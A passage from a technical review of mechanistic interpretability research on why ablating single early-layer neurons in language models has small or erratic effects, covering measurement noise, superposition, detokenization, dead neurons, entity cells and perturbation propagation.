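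The noise floor is probably higher for early neurons. Ablating a neuron in layer 2 changes the rounding errors in every later layer. Ablating one in the last layer leaves all earlier layers identical in the two runs, so their rounding errors cancel. A sham change should therefore be made in the same layer as the neuron under test.

### Mishra's measurements of single neurons

*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that single-neuron effects are too small to measure. Mishra studied two models at each of two sizes, about 1.5 billion and about 7 billion parameters. At each size, one was a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the other was a Qwen2.5 model without that reasoning training. The task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and each run used 128 worked solutions that the model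 had got right as calibration data.

Mishra measured the loss on the model's reasoning tokens. The final answer would be a poor choice because the model has usually already stated it in its reasoning, and the loss on it is at most 0.004. He describes mean ablation for attention heads, taking the mean over the calibration data. For neurons, he reports the effect of ablating groups of one to several hundred. These results cover one model family, and the counts he gives are for the smaller distilled model, which has 250,880 neurons.

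The median effect of a single neuron was 0.000024 in absolute size, about a quarter of the measurement floor of 0.0001. Mishra estimated that floor from a sham change on the scale of rounding error.

He also split the calibration data in half, scored the neurons on each half, and compared the rankings. This split-half agreement is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

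| Neurons per group | Split-half rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

Above 100 neurons, agreement stayed over 0.8. Mishra then compared the effect of ablating each of 50 groups of 100 neurons with the sum of the effects of ablating its neurons one at a time. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, which would mean that removing the neurons improves the predictions. But ablating the whole group made the predictions worse in 45 of the 50, and the group's effect was typically about a tenth the size of the sum. Mishra concludes that individual effects cancel, and that attributing reasoning to single neurons is "numerically ill-posed at this scale".

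### Is single-neuron attribution ill-posed?

That conclusion is too strong. The effect of one neuron on one input is a well-defined number, and Mishra's evidence shows only that he could not measure it for a typical neuron with his precision and data. He loaded his models in bfloat16. Float32 has 16 more significant binary digits, which makes its rounding steps 65,536 times finer. Even if the noise floor fell by only a factor of 1,000, it would be at 0.0000001, far below the median effect. He could keep the same weights, because converting them from bfloat16 to float32 is exact.

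Agreement rises with group size, which also suggests that rounding causes much of the noise. Each ablation incurs rounding error once, however many neurons it covers, so if the real differences grow with group size, larger groups should be easier to rank. If most of the noise came from each neuron's own variation between inputs, combining 100 random neurons would add up their noise along with their real differences, and the groups would be no easier to rank than single neurons. However, interactions between neurons could also make agreement rise with group size, and neither explanation fits the correlation of −0.366 for groups of three, which suggests that the estimates for small groups are very uncertain.

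The negative sums look like a measurement problem too. If the single-neuron effects were random errors around zero, about half of the sums would be positive, and 50 negative ones in a row would be practically impossible. Something must have shifted the scores in one direction. A shift of just −0.00001 per neuron, a tenth of the floor, would add −0.001 to a sum over 100 neurons, which is ten times the floor and could easily outweigh the group's real effect. Measuring the group directly would include such a shift only once. The shift could come from rounding or from the way Mishra scored the neurons. He says in his limitations section that he used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of an ablation from a gradient, and that its rankings correlated only 0.65 with those from true ablation. These sums therefore do not establish real cancellation, though it is still possible.

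A median below the floor is also weak evidence about the neurons that matter most. When Mishra ablated the 1% of neurons with the highest importance scores, the loss rose by 0.70. Ablating random groups, some up to ten times as large, raised it by 0.007–0.085. The scores must therefore help identify which neurons are important. A rank correlation can miss this because it gives every neuron equal weight, including the great majority with almost no effect.

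Yavuz found bfloat16 too coarse for measuring single-neuron effects in Qwen3-0.6B, so repeated the experiment in float32. The model answered two-option questions about capital cities, and Yavuz measured the logit difference between the options after zeroing each of the 4,096 subsets of 12 chosen neurons. The sum of the neurons' separate effects predicted their joint effects with an R² of 0.99 and a slope of 1.00. The same neuron, in layer 14, had the largest effect on each of the ten original questions and ten new ones.

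So single-neuron effects can be both repeatable and additive. But Yavuz chose neurons for their large effects, and all of them were in layers 14 and 21, outside the first quarter of the model. The neurons responded almost identically to every question. Replacing their activations with those from other questions about capitals changed almost nothing, so the repeatable effect came from a nearly constant signal with no visible connection to the city in question.

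Several of Mishra's difficulties would remain at higher precision. A typical effect of 0.000024 would still be tiny, changing the probability of a token by about 0.002%. Float32 would not reduce the variation between problems either, or make 128 solutions more representative. The choice of sample can matter a lot. When Mishra used his scores to decide which attention heads to remove from the larger distilled model, one scoring method's advantage over another was −7.2, +22.8 and −18.8 percentage points in three runs with different calibration samples. The average would also still hide rare effects. For example, a neuron that raises the loss by 0.24 on one token in 10,000 has an average effect of 0.000024.

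### Are early layers noisier?

Mishra does not break down his neuron results by layer, so they cannot show whether early neurons are harder to measure than late ones. His only figures for early layers are for attention heads. In the larger distilled model, he removed three randomly chosen early heads, one at a time. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points for the first, rose by 1.8 for the second and fell by 45.4 for the third. He draws no conclusion from these figures. They describe differences between heads, whereas the complaint about early neurons is that a single neuron's effect varies between inputs.

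No published study appears to report that variation layer by layer or compare the repeatability of single-neuron scores between layers, so the evidence that early neurons have more variable effects is indirect.

Some studies do compare the average size of effects across layers. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) studied neurons whose activations correlate strongly across five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small. They zeroed all such neurons in one layer at a time, and the damage was by far the largest in the first layer. Zeroing the remaining neurons, about 95% of the total, had little effect in any layer. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) suggests the opposite. Ablating about 400 neurons in layer 2 usually left the output unchanged, while in layers 7 and 12 the number was only 200–300. However, its "neurons"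 are coordinates of the hidden state. Both studies also ablated neurons in groups, so neither shows how much the effect varies from one neuron to another.

OpenAI's work on explaining neurons is not much help here either. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to describe what activates each neuron. Some experiments scored the descriptions by ablation, but the main scores measure how well a description predicts the neuron's activations. These scores fall in deeper layers, according to Bau Lab's summary of the work, *Automated Interpretability*. That suggests that early neurons respond to simpler patterns in the text, but it is not evidence about the effects of ablating them. OpenAI notes in its announcement that the explanations do not cover a neuron's downstream effects.

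The strongest layer-by-layer evidence of noise comes from gradients, which predict the effect of a very small change. Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, compared the gradients from fine-tuning Gemma-4 in bfloat16 and in float32. On long prompts, the two sets of gradients were almost identical in the upper third of the model and nearly unrelated in the lower third. This mismatch was much smaller in Qwen3.8-27B.

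Limited numerical precision was not the only cause. On prompts with images, Lee added 0.01% random noise to the hidden states of the 12-billion-parameter model while computing in float32. In seven of ten measurements, this noise alone substantially changed the gradient in the lowest layers. Two almost identical states could therefore give quite different predictions for the effect of the same small change to an early layer, and a prediction computed accurately in float32 for one input might not hold for a very similar one. Lee traced most of this sensitivity to the MLP blocks in layers 19–21 of 48, well after the early layers. The same noise had much less effect on long text prompts. Lee also zeroed the outputs of whole MLP blocks at some token positions but did not ablate single neurons, so the gradient results are only indirect evidence about single neurons.

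Khatri's results suggest that rounding error itself builds up slowly. Relative error in the residual stream grew by about 1% per block, and deeper blocks were typically only 1.6 times as noisy as the third. Ordinary rounding may therefore make early neurons somewhat harder to measure, but probably not by orders of magnitude.

A fairly simple direct test would be to ablate a few hundred random neurons from each layer in float32 and record each neuron's effect on every prompt. The comparison should match neurons by how often they fire, because a neuron that rarely fires has a more variable effect in any layer. It should also report the standard deviation both by itself and relative to the mean. If early neurons have smaller average effects than late neurons, their relative variation will be higher even if the standard deviation is the same.

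## Why one early neuron carries so little of a behaviour

Better precision and larger samples make a small effect easier to measure, but they don't make it larger. The usual explanation for the small effects starts with the fact that early layers turn fragments of text into representations of words, names and phrases, and there are far more of these than neurons.

### From word pieces to words

Tokens often don't correspond to units of meaning. As *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) points out, Llama-2-7B receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". "Hawaii" is two tokens with a capital letter and four without. Even when every word has its own token, the meaning can belong to the combination, as in "social security". Researchers call the process of combining tokens into meaningful units detokenization.

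Most detokenization, in which a model combines a word's tokens into one representation, happens early. *Token Erasure* found that in the early layers of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, the state at the last token of a long word or name loses information about the separate tokens, presumably because a representation of the whole replaces it. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to trace the detokenization of English words in Llama-2-7B to a two-stage process in layer 1. Across twelve models from eight families, the process took 1–5 layers in models with rotary position encoding, which most current models use, and 5–10 layers in models that learn a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does.

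A model can take several layers to recognise a name. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, reprint an example in which Ghandeharioun and colleagues translated a model's hidden states at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into text. In layers 1 and 2 the text describes a country in the United Kingdom, in layer 4 it describes a royal title, and only in layer 6 does it describe Diana herself.

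Much of this work is memory. A model cannot work out from "Michael" and "Jordan" that the combination is a basketball player, so it has to store that fact. Cheng and colleagues gave a model an explicit table for this. Their module, Engram, uses the last two or three tokens to look up a stored vector and adds it to the residual stream, with a gate that shrinks the vector if it doesn't fit the context. In a 12-layer model, a single table helped most in the second layer, where it lowered the loss from 1.808 to 1.770, and it helped less the deeper they put it. The table added 1.6 billion parameters, which may account for some of the gain, but not for the difference between layers.

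Layer 5 of a 27-billion-parameter model with Engram resembled layer 12 of a similar model without it. Switching off Engram's tables after training left the model with only 29–44% of its performance on factual questions but 81–93% on reading comprehension. A later released model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, has Engram layers in blocks 2 and 15, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026).

An ordinary model has to use attention and MLP neurons to recognise pairs of tokens that mean something as a unit. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which gives about 16 billion possible pairs. If only one pair in 10,000 meant something as a unit, there would still be 1.6 million such pairs, or fourteen for every neuron in the first eight layers.

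### Superposition

A feature here is any recognisable property of the input, such as the presence of a particular phrase. A model can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is a pattern of activation over several neurons and the patterns overlap, which is called superposition. A neuron that takes part in the patterns of several unrelated features is called polysemantic.

Features that share neurons interfere with each other. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, one feature is present and its pattern partly matches that of an absent feature. The model can deal with this by ignoring weak matches. In simultaneous interference, both features are present and their patterns add up, which is much harder to undo.

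Rare features rarely interfere with each other by being active at the same time. If two independent features each occur with probability p, they occur together with probability p². As features get rarer, this probability shrinks much faster than the benefit of representing a feature, which is proportional to p. Two-word phrases are an extreme case, since two different phrases can never end at the same position.

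Gurnee and colleagues show how five features that never occur together can share two numbers. Each feature is a point on a circle, 72 degrees from its neighbours. To read a feature back, the model takes the dot product of the current point with that feature's point, subtracts a threshold and replaces negative results with zero. If the circle's squared radius is 1.447 and the threshold is 0.447, the feature that is present reads as 1 and the other four read as 0.

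Now suppose that two features with one other between them are present together, so that their points add up. Both then read 0, while the absent feature between them reads 0.447. The scheme therefore works only for features that never occur together.

The construction also works for more than five features, but the points are closer together, so the radius and threshold have to grow. For 100 features, the squared radius is 507 and the threshold 506. Gurnee and colleagues therefore treat large input weights together with strongly negative biases as a sign of superposition. They found both mostly in the first quarter of the layers in the seven Pythia models they studied. This evidence is only suggestive, because the construction, unlike a real layer, has a separate output unit for every feature, and something else could produce the same weights.

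### A feature spread over twenty neurons

A toy case shows how superposition affects ablation. Suppose twenty neurons each supply 5% of the signal for "social security", and a unit in a later layer switches on when it receives at least 78% of the full signal. The threshold filters out interference. A different phrase that shares three of the twenty neurons supplies only 15%, so the unit stays off.

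Removing any one of the twenty neurons leaves 95% of the signal, and the later unit stays on. Removing any four leaves 80%, which is still enough, but removing a fifth leaves 75% and the unit switches off. A researcher who ablates the neurons one at a time would therefore measure zero effect for all twenty, although the unit depends on them completely. The fifth neuron is no more important than the others, and removing it has an effect only because four are already gone.

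The same arrangement can also make a neuron's effect erratic. On some prompts, a typo or an unusual context may weaken the full signal. If the signal starts at 82%, removing one neuron lowers it to 77.9%, just below the 78% needed to keep the unit on. Removing the neuron therefore has a large effect on the few prompts where the signal starts between 78% and about 82%, and none on the rest.

Removing a neuron also weakens other features. If every neuron takes part in 100 features, a layer of 14,336 neurons holds 71,680 features, five times the number of neurons. Removing five neurons to switch off "social security" would also weaken nearly 500 other features, most of them by 5%. Because "social security" is rare, the combined damage to those other features on general text could easily exceed the damage to "social security" itself.

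Real units need not have such a sharp threshold. If the later unit responded in proportion to its input, each removal would lower its output by 5%. The neurons may also be spread across layers. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) proposes that a model may store the same word in more than one layer, so ablating all the relevant neurons in a single layer might not be enough.

### Compound words in Pythia

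Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in real models with a method they call sparse probing. They train a linear classifier to detect a feature from the activations of at most k neurons, and vary k. If one neuron is enough, that neuron tracks the feature closely. If the classifier needs several, the model may have spread the feature over them, or it may have built the feature out of simpler ones, as "living female footballer" combines three properties.

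The study tested 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose parts have different meanings on their own. For each compound, it used 2,000 short passages that end in the compound and 8,000 that end in a pair containing only one of its words. In Pythia, the attention and MLP blocks of a layer run in parallel, so neurons in layer 0 depend only on the current token. Layer 1 is the first in which a neuron can detect a pair.

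Many single neurons separated the two sets of passages almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also fired on many unrelated phrases, so the separation is not strong evidence against superposition. One neuron in layer 1 of the smallest model fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a search through 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words that begin with "Schönhe", so anyone who looked only at those examples would have mistaken it for a detector of German words.

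The researchers show three neurons from the same layer that each fire on "social security". Each mostly doesn't fire when only one of the two words is present, but it does fire on unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. The sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed. They give similar examples for all 21 compounds, using neurons in layers 1–3 of the 16-layer Pythia-1B.

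These results show where information about a phrase is available, but not how much the model's output depends on any of these neurons. A classifier may need only three neurons while the model uses many more, since extra neurons widen the gap between the right phrase and its competitors. Gurnee and colleagues do not report ablations of the compound-word neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues ablated neurons that respond to a single kind of context, which they found mostly in middle layers. One neuron in layer 6 of Pythia-1B, for example, fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Others respond to French or to patent documents. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such features get dedicated neurons because they matter for many tokens and often occur together with other features, which makes interference more harmful. Setting one of these neurons to zero raised the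 loss in its own context and barely changed it in others.

Ablating one neuron increased the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The effect was 40 times smaller in the larger model, which has 43 times as many neurons. Two models are too few to establish a general relationship between model size and effect, but even a neuron with a single clear role can evidently have a tiny effect, so a small effect alone is not evidence of superposition.

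The researchers also ablated single neurons that track facts about people, such as gender or occupation, and saw very little effect on the model's answers. They suggest that either earlier neurons had already computed the fact or other neurons could make up for the loss.

### Dead and rarely active neurons in OPT

Some early neurons have small effects because they hardly ever fire. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied the OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's nonlinearity outputs exactly zero whenever its input is negative, so it is easy to tell whether a neuron is active. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens of varied text. Nearly all of these "dead" neurons are in the first half of the network.

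Ablating a dead neuron changes nothing, whichever replacement value is used, because its activation is always zero and so are its mean and any resampled value. If 70% of a layer's neurons are dead, the median effect is exactly zero, even if the other 30% all have large effects and the layer has no superposition.

Many of the neurons that do fire are specialised. Voita and colleagues call a neuron a token detector if a group of at most five tokens accounts for at least 95% of its activations, and the neuron fires at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appears. The tokens in a group are usually variants of the same word. The largest model has 5,351 of these neurons, about 0.2% of the total, and the detectors in each layer mostly cover tokens that those in the layers below do not. The researchers found similar detectors for two- and three-token sequences.

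Averaging over ordinary text hides the effect of such a detector, as it does for any neuron that rarely fires. If the detector's word makes up one token in 100,000, and ablating the neuron raises the loss by 0.5 each time the word appears, the average loss rises by only 0.000005. A sample of 25,600 tokens would have a 77% chance of not containing the word. The effect would be easy to measure on prompts that contain it.

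Voita and colleagues explain these dedicated neurons by arguing that the patterns early layers detect are simple and fairly few, so a model can give some of them their own neurons, while the more abstract concepts in later layers are too numerous. Gurnee and colleagues argue nearly the reverse. Both may be right about different features, because a vocabulary has only tens of thousands of single tokens, whereas there are millions of names and phrases. Model size could also explain some of the difference. Voita and colleagues found that dedicated neurons become more common with size, and their largest OPT model has almost ten times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model in the probing study.

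OPT dates from 2022, and its early layers may not be typical of current models. Newer models use smooth gated nonlinearities that rarely output exactly zero, so they have no exact equivalent of a dead neuron. The earlier figures for Gemma-2-2B also suggest that its neurons are active much more often than OPT's.

Early neurons may also differ between models in what they write to the residual stream. In OPT, over 80% of token detectors write a vector that points away from the token that triggered them, which helps to remove that token from the stream. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared input and output weights in 12 newer models and found the opposite tendency in early and middle layers, where neurons more often strengthen the direction they detect. They studied all neurons, not only token detectors, so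 the two findings are compatible, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about applying the OPT results to newer models.

### How Pythia looks up an athlete's sport

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how the early layers of Pythia 2.8B look up which sport an athlete plays. It studied how the model completes prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for about 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players.

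They first narrowed down where the lookup happens. Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the first name to the position of the surname. The MLP blocks in layers 2–6 turn the two names into a representation that a linear classifier can read the sport from, and attention heads in later layers carry the answer to the end of the prompt. Those five MLP blocks are in the first quarter of the 32-layer model and contain 51,200 neurons. With nearly everything else removed, the five blocks still gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

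The researchers then tested two hypotheses about how the five blocks do this. The simpler one, single-step detokenization, is a version of the twenty-neuron example in which each neuron detects combinations of names directly. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, M + J − 1), where M and J are 1 if "Michael" and "Jordan" respectively are present and 0 otherwise, fires only when both names are present. To save neurons, each one responds to many athletes, and each athlete activates many neurons. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also fire on "Tim Jordan", but every neuron covers a different set of athletes, so these errors would largely cancel.

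If this were right, the five blocks would work independently. The team mean-ablated the connection between each pair of blocks, and performance dropped significantly, especially for connections from layer 2. The blocks therefore seem to build on each other's results, although later blocks might merely rely on some fixed change that layer 2 makes to every name.

The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person, since they respond to the name and not to the question. The team chose nine facts that the model could recall about Michael Jordan and mean-ablated each neuron in the five blocks, one at a time, at the token "Jordan". The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. The one exception was a moderate correlation between the effects on the year he entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympic Games, perhaps because both answers are years.

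A further implication is that the neurons which pass the sport on to later attention heads do the combining of names themselves. To check this, the team compared average activations on four sets of names:

(Michael Jordan) − (other first names + Jordan) − (Michael + other surnames) + (names with neither).

The result is zero if a neuron only adds up evidence from the two names, and positive if it requires both. By this measure, most of the combining had already happened in earlier neurons, and the nonlinearities of the neurons that feed directly into the later head accounted for a median of only 23% of it.

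The test on nine facts is the closest the study comes to a survey of single-neuron effects in early layers, but its low correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. If most of the 51,200 effects were close to the measurement floor, rounding error alone would keep the correlations low, whatever the mechanism. The team also acknowledged that later components might partly compensate for each ablation. The other two tests support the same conclusion without relying on measurements of one ablated neuron's tiny effect.

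The team called its alternative hash and lookup. Under this hypothesis, the first few blocks scramble each pair of names into a code unlike the code for any other pair, and the later blocks use that code to look up the sport. Scrambling would help because the blocks receive the two names as a sum. Michael Jordan plus Tim Duncan equals Michael Duncan plus Tim Jordan, so if a neuron fires whenever a weighted sum passes a threshold, and it fires for both real players, it must also fire for at least one of the invented ones.

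A linear classifier identified an athlete's sport from the unprocessed names about 50% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Its accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger increase at layer 5. Pure scrambling would have hidden the sport from the classifier until the lookup began. The MLP blocks also responded more strongly to real athletes than to invented name combinations, even in layer 1. But some scrambling does occur. When the team swapped surnames between two athletes, the block outputs typically moved 60–70% of the way to what they would be if the new names were unrelated to the old ones, compared with 20–40% for blocks with randomly shuffled weights. The strict version of hash and lookup is therefore false, but the team could not refute the looser version, in which scrambling and lookup overlap, because it was too vague.

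The researchers gave up on a neuron-by-neuron account. They recommended treating the early MLP blocks as a black box that turns several tokens into one representation, and studying how later layers use it. They argued mainly that memorised facts have no structure to discover. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone work out that George Brett plays baseball, so they saw no reason for training to produce meaningful intermediate steps. Small networks they trained to memorise arbitrary labels were no easier to interpret. In a later comment, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and favoured other approaches.

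Their failure is limited evidence by itself, since they tested two specific hypotheses on one task in one fairly small model. The argument about memorisation should apply more generally, to any arbitrary association between tokens and meaning, including the names and idioms that much larger models store.

### Early neurons that respond to one thing

Even the athlete lookup contained a neuron with a recognisable role. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 is more active on a random baseball player than on a random other athlete about 89% of the time. Mean ablation raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, equivalent to lowering the probability of the right answer from 85% to 75%. Zero ablation raised the loss to 0.559, equivalent to a probability of 57%. The neuron clearly matters for this behaviour, but the size of its effect depends heavily on the replacement value. It also fires on "External"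 in Wikipedia's "External Links", so it is not purely a baseball neuron.

The best newer evidence for such neurons comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* by Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), who searched for "entity cells", neurons that respond consistently to one named person, place or thing. For each of 200 popular entities, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and ranked every neuron in the model by how strongly and steadily it responded at the end of the name. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, the top-ranked neuron was in layers 0–5 for 99% of the entities.

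These neurons seem to respond to the entity and not just to a string of tokens. The layer 2 neuron for Barack Obama also ranked first for most misspellings of his name, and the neuron for Paris ranked first when the name was written in other scripts. Japan and the Empire of Japan share a neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid.

Yona and colleagues tested whether a neuron matters by multiplying its activation by numbers from 1 down to −3. At −3, a score for the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test for this kind of selective loss, all of them in layers 1–5.

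Multiplying the neuron's output by −3, however, goes further than ablation in the usual sense. It reverses the output and triples it, so the change is four times as large as setting it to zero. In the twenty-neuron example, this would do as much damage as removing four neurons. The test shows that the neuron can disrupt recall of one entity without affecting another, but it doesn't measure how much the model would lose without the neuron.

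The researchers also tried the reverse. They replaced the name in a question with "X", set the hidden state there to an average over many entities, and activated the neuron for the missing entity. They used 109 questions the model could answer when the name was present, meaning the right answer was among its five most likely next tokens. Activating the correct neuron put the right answer back in the top five in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% for another entity's neuron. This is impressive for a single neuron, but the researchers chose the activation strength separately for each entity, with multipliers of up to 200, which probably inflates the result.

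The evidence is much weaker outside the Qwen family. For each model, the table shows how many of the 200 neurons passed the suppression test, and how many of those also restored recall when activated together with up to four other neurons.

| Model | Passed suppression test | Also passed activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
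| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

The top neurons in the other four models also tended to be in deeper layers and more widely spread. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data might explain why Qwen differs, but they did not test this.

Entity cells are compatible with superposition. In small artificial models, the most important features tend to get their own neurons while rarer ones share neurons, and Yona and colleagues deliberately chose popular entities. An obscure footballer may well have no dedicated neuron. They also picked the best neuron for each entity out of about 530,000, so their results describe exceptional neurons. Some first-layer neurons in Llama 3.1 also respond to recognisable patterns, so Qwen is not the only current model family with interpretable early neurons.

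No one has yet directly tested how common each kind of neuron is. Of the newer studies, only Yona and colleagues intervened on single early neurons, and they did so by amplifying activations. Repeating the compound-word experiments in a current model, with ordinary mean ablation on prompts that contain each phrase, would show how often an early neuron has a small effect because it produces the behaviour together with other neurons, and how often because few inputs depend on it.

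## How later layers damp, amplify or offset the change

Ablating a single early-layer neuron has a small or erratic effect partly because many neurons share a feature, and partly because of how the later attention and MLP blocks respond.

### A product of Jacobians

Let r be the residual stream that a block receives, at all token positions together. The block computes an output F(r) and passes on r + F(r). If an ablation has altered r by a small vector δ, the block's output changes by approximately J δ. Here J is the block's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output entry with respect to every input entry. The next block therefore receives a change of

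δ + J δ = (I + J) δ,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. Each later block multiplies the change again, using its own Jacobian. After n blocks the change is approximately

δₙ = (I + Jₙ) … (I + J₂)(I + J₁) δ₀, where δ₀ = (ã − a) v.

If σ stays fixed, the logit difference changes by δₙ · (u₁ − u₂) / σ, where δₙ is taken at the final token.

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each route the change can take. The term with no Jacobian is the direct effect. A term with one Jacobian is a route through one later block, a term with two is a route through two, and so on. For a neuron in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, the 58 later blocks give 58 routes through one block, 1,653 through two, and 2⁵⁸ in total, or about 288 quadrillion.

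The formula does not determine whether the change grows or shrinks. Suppose the change keeps its direction and each block only lengthens or shortens it by 2%. The table shows the resulting length of a change that starts at length 1.

| What the later blocks do | Neuron in layer 2 (58 blocks) | Neuron in layer 28 (6 blocks) |
|---|---|---|
| Each lengthens it by 2% | 3.15 | 1.13 |
| Each shortens it by 2% | 0.31 | 0.89 |
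| Half lengthen it, half shorten it | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A longer chain of blocks widens the range of possible outcomes, but it doesn't by itself make early layers more sensitive. Their sensitivity depends on the Jacobians, which vary between prompts because the attention weights and the slopes of the nonlinearities vary. If one prompt were in the first row of the table and another in the second, the same change to the same early neuron would have ten times the effect for the first prompt as for the second.

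Effects along different routes can also cancel. If the direct route raises the logit difference by 0.30 and a route through one later block lowers it by 0.28, the total effect is only 0.02. On a prompt where the second route lowers it by only 0.10, the total is 0.20, ten times as much. Such cancellation also causes errors in gradient-based estimates of an ablation's effect. A change can also keep its full length but rotate until it is orthogonal to u₁ − u₂, so that it no longer affects the logit difference.

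The approximation holds only for small changes and fails when an ablation pushes a later unit across a threshold, as in the twenty-neuron example.

### What normalisation adds

The Jacobian of each block includes the normalisation of its input. With S for the root mean square of the stream x, and leaving out the learned scale, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, give the derivative of RMSNorm as

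(1/S) × (I − x xᵀ / |x|²).

The bracket removes the part of the change parallel to the residual stream, since changing a vector's length doesn't alter its normalised version. The block doesn't receive that part, although the residual stream still carries it forward. The factor 1/S shrinks the rest of the change if S is above 1 and enlarges it if S is below 1. Layer normalisation does the same after subtracting the mean.

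A change of a given length therefore has less effect on a block if the stream is longer. A change of length 1 at right angles to the stream turns the normalised stream by 5.7 degrees if the stream has length 10, but by only 0.57 degrees if it has length 100. The stream gets longer with depth, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) cites earlier work reporting that this growth is roughly exponential. If a change from an early neuron stays the same length, it has most of its influence on the next few layers and is a very small part of the stream by the end of the model.

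### How injected changes travel

Jaca and colleagues added small perturbations to the embedding of one token in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and measured the size of the resulting difference after every layer. The difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the model, and shrank in the last layers. They found the same pattern in a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 model.

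In the level stretch, the size of the difference was proportional to the initial perturbation raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, so doubling the perturbation almost exactly doubled the difference, as expected from the product of Jacobians. This relationship failed only for perturbations so small that rounding error dominated.

The growth in the first layers is slightly surprising, because those are the only layers where the MLP block, without its normalisation, shrinks an average perturbation. The perturbation probably grows because the residual stream still has a small norm there, so normalisation enlarges any change before it reaches the block. The residual connection also carries the original change forward regardless of what the block adds.

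These measurements are only a rough guide to ablation. The perturbations pointed in random directions, whereas a neuron always writes along the same vector v, which later layers may be especially sensitive or insensitive to. The perturbations also entered before layer 0, whereas a neuron in layer 5 or 6 writes to the stream after much of the early growth is over. How much the change from an ablation grows may therefore depend on which early layer the neuron is in.

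Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting the Disturbance* that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct damps injected changes. They added a vector for a concept such as "origami" to the residual stream and compared the result with an undisturbed run. The part of the difference along the injected vector decayed exponentially over the following layers, and the cosine similarity between the two runs' residual streams returned towards 1. They conclude that the network actively removes perturbations.

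Cosine similarity is weak evidence that later layers damp the change. Suppose the stream and the injected change both have length 10 and are at right angles. The similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed streams is then 0.71. If later layers add the same vectors to both until the undisturbed stream has length 100, the similarity rises to 0.995, even though the change is as large as before. The decay along the injected vector is better evidence, but the change may have shifted to other directions instead of disappearing.

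In another experiment, they injected a vector into one of five sentences at layer 2 and asked the model which one. They then decoded an answer from the residual stream at each layer. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and accuracy rose from 28% at layer 4 to 72% at layer 20. This suggests that the effects of the injection became easier to read from the stream while the injected vector itself faded.

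The output shifts they measured do not follow a simple trend with depth either. On factual questions whose right answer is "no", injections at layer 0 moved the logit difference between "yes" and "no" by an average of 1.66. The average shift was 0.50 at layer 4 and 0.12 at layer 8. From layer 16 onwards it was about 0.4, in the opposite direction to the shift at layer 8. The injected vectors had the same lengths at every layer, but the stream was short at layer 0, so they were a much larger share of it there, which could explain the large shift.

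Some evidence suggests a more specific kind of damping, in which a layer partly cancels what the previous layer wrote. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares the vectors that different layers add to the stream. In five of seven major open model families, it finds that adjacent layers tend to write in opposing directions throughout the first two-thirds of the network, on nearly all tokens. If a layer removes 40% of whatever the previous layer wrote, it also removes 40% of the change that an ablation makes there. However, opposing directions on ordinary text could also come from constant vectors that the two layers always write, which would stay the same after an ablation and so would not offset the change.

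### Whole early layers and single neurons

Early layers look very important when researchers remove whole layers. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) bypassed one layer at a time and measured the increase in loss. In transformers, loss rose most when they bypassed layers near the input, often with a large spike at layer 0, as in Qwen3-8B. Even the largest models they tested, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, depended most on their early layers.

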